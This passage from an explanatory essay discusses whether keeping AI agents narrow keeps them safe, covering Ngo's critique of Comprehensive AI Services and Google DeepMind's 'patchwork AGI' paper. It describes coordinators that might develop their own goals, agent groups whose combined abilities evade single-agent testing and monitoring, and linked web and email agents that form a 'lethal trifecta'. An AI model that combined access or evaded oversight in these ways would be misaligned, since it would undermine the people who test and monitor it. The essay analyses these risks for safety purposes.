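In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Richard Ngo agreed with Drexler that AI services would probably replace people at most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. But he thought Drexler's plan faced a dilemma, because powerful services are hard to make safe individually, and weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

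Ngo gave several reasons why combining separate services would be hard. Many tasks don't divide neatly. For example, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind while writing about them, and he could not see how separate services for understanding and for writing would share it. People also use the same mental abilities for most tasks, so rebuilding those abilities in every service would be wasteful. And if humans have to specify what each part does, the result will probably lose to a system that learns its own internal structure.

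The evidence on training supports the point about shared abilities fairly well. Training models on one kind of task often made them better at others, though it sometimes made them worse at following instructions. Kim and colleagues found that dividing tasks between a coordinator and sub-agents worked much better than using a single agent on financial questions, but much worse on crafting tasks. Ngo was right that some work is hard to divide, but a lot of valuable office work isn't.

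His most worrying argument concerns the system that must decide which services to use and how to combine them for a new task. That system needs a broad understanding of the world and must follow plans over long periods, so it may be the kind of agent Drexler hoped to avoid. Anthropic's Research feature has this structure on a small scale. A general model directs sub-agents whose individual tasks are limited, and restricting the sub-agents does little to restrict the model that directs them.

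Ngo's argument depends on such a coordinator developing goals of its own, and nothing in the products so far shows that it would. He conceded that a superintelligence made of services would be significantly less likely to cause an existential catastrophe than a unified one. But he expected unified agents, once someone built them, to eventually overtake it because they would have a more efficient structure and put more effort into improving themselves. He therefore thought technical researchers should concentrate on unified agents, though he was less sure of this than of his other claims.

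### When narrow agents add up to a general one

Another problem is that keeping each agent narrow may not prevent general AI. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind argue that AGI could first appear as a "patchwork" of individually less capable agents. In their example, one agent coordinates a financial report, a second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth analyses them with code. Together they can produce a report that none of them could produce alone.

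They expect economics to push in this direction. The most powerful model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses will use cheaper specialists, and standards such as MCP help those specialists find and use one another. The change could be gradual, or sudden if someone introduces a better coordinator. People might even do some of the narrow jobs while the agents set the objectives.

Such a patchwork of agents would be hard to recognise. A company can test a single agent before release, but a patchwork has no release date and may have no single owner to test it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for groups of agents that regularly solve problems beyond any member's ability, and for stable clusters that exchange a lot of information. If a group can solve problems its members can't, testing a narrow agent without the other agents it can call would understate its abilities, just as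 testing a model without tools does.

The mergers give this argument mixed support. The leading companies have put more and more abilities into one general model instead of assembling an economy of cheap specialists. Individual agents have also improved faster than the argument may have assumed. The paper describes most models as unable to complete software tasks longer than three hours, whereas METR now reports time horizons of up to 27 hours. At least in hacking, general-purpose models have become dangerous without being part of a patchwork of agents.

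Kim and colleagues' agent teams made a large gain on financial questions, which fits the paper's example surprisingly well. But the teams mostly consisted of copies of one general model, so the gain came from dividing the work and doesn't show that agents with different narrow skills would be generally intelligent as a group.

The safety warning still applies after the mergers, because the risk depends on what agents can reach together. Connecting narrow products can therefore undo the protection that came from separating them. Suppose a hotel-search agent reads the web, a separate email agent reads the inbox, and each can send messages to the other. Together they have the same lethal trifecta as one merged assistant, even if different companies make them.

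Tomašev and colleagues propose several layers of defence, including safety standards for individual agents, monitoring of the whole network, regulation, and markets whose rules discourage harmful behaviour. They would keep these markets away from the open internet and real financial systems, allow only approved connections, and have people check what leaves. This has the same drawback as Lockdown Mode, since an agent cut off from the web and from payments can't book a hotel.

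The proposal to keep systems narrow also has to deal with divided responsibility. If a search agent, an email agent and a payment agent together send a user's money to a fraudulent hotel, each company may see only a normal request in its records. A company that runs a merged assistant can at least record the whole sequence in one log.
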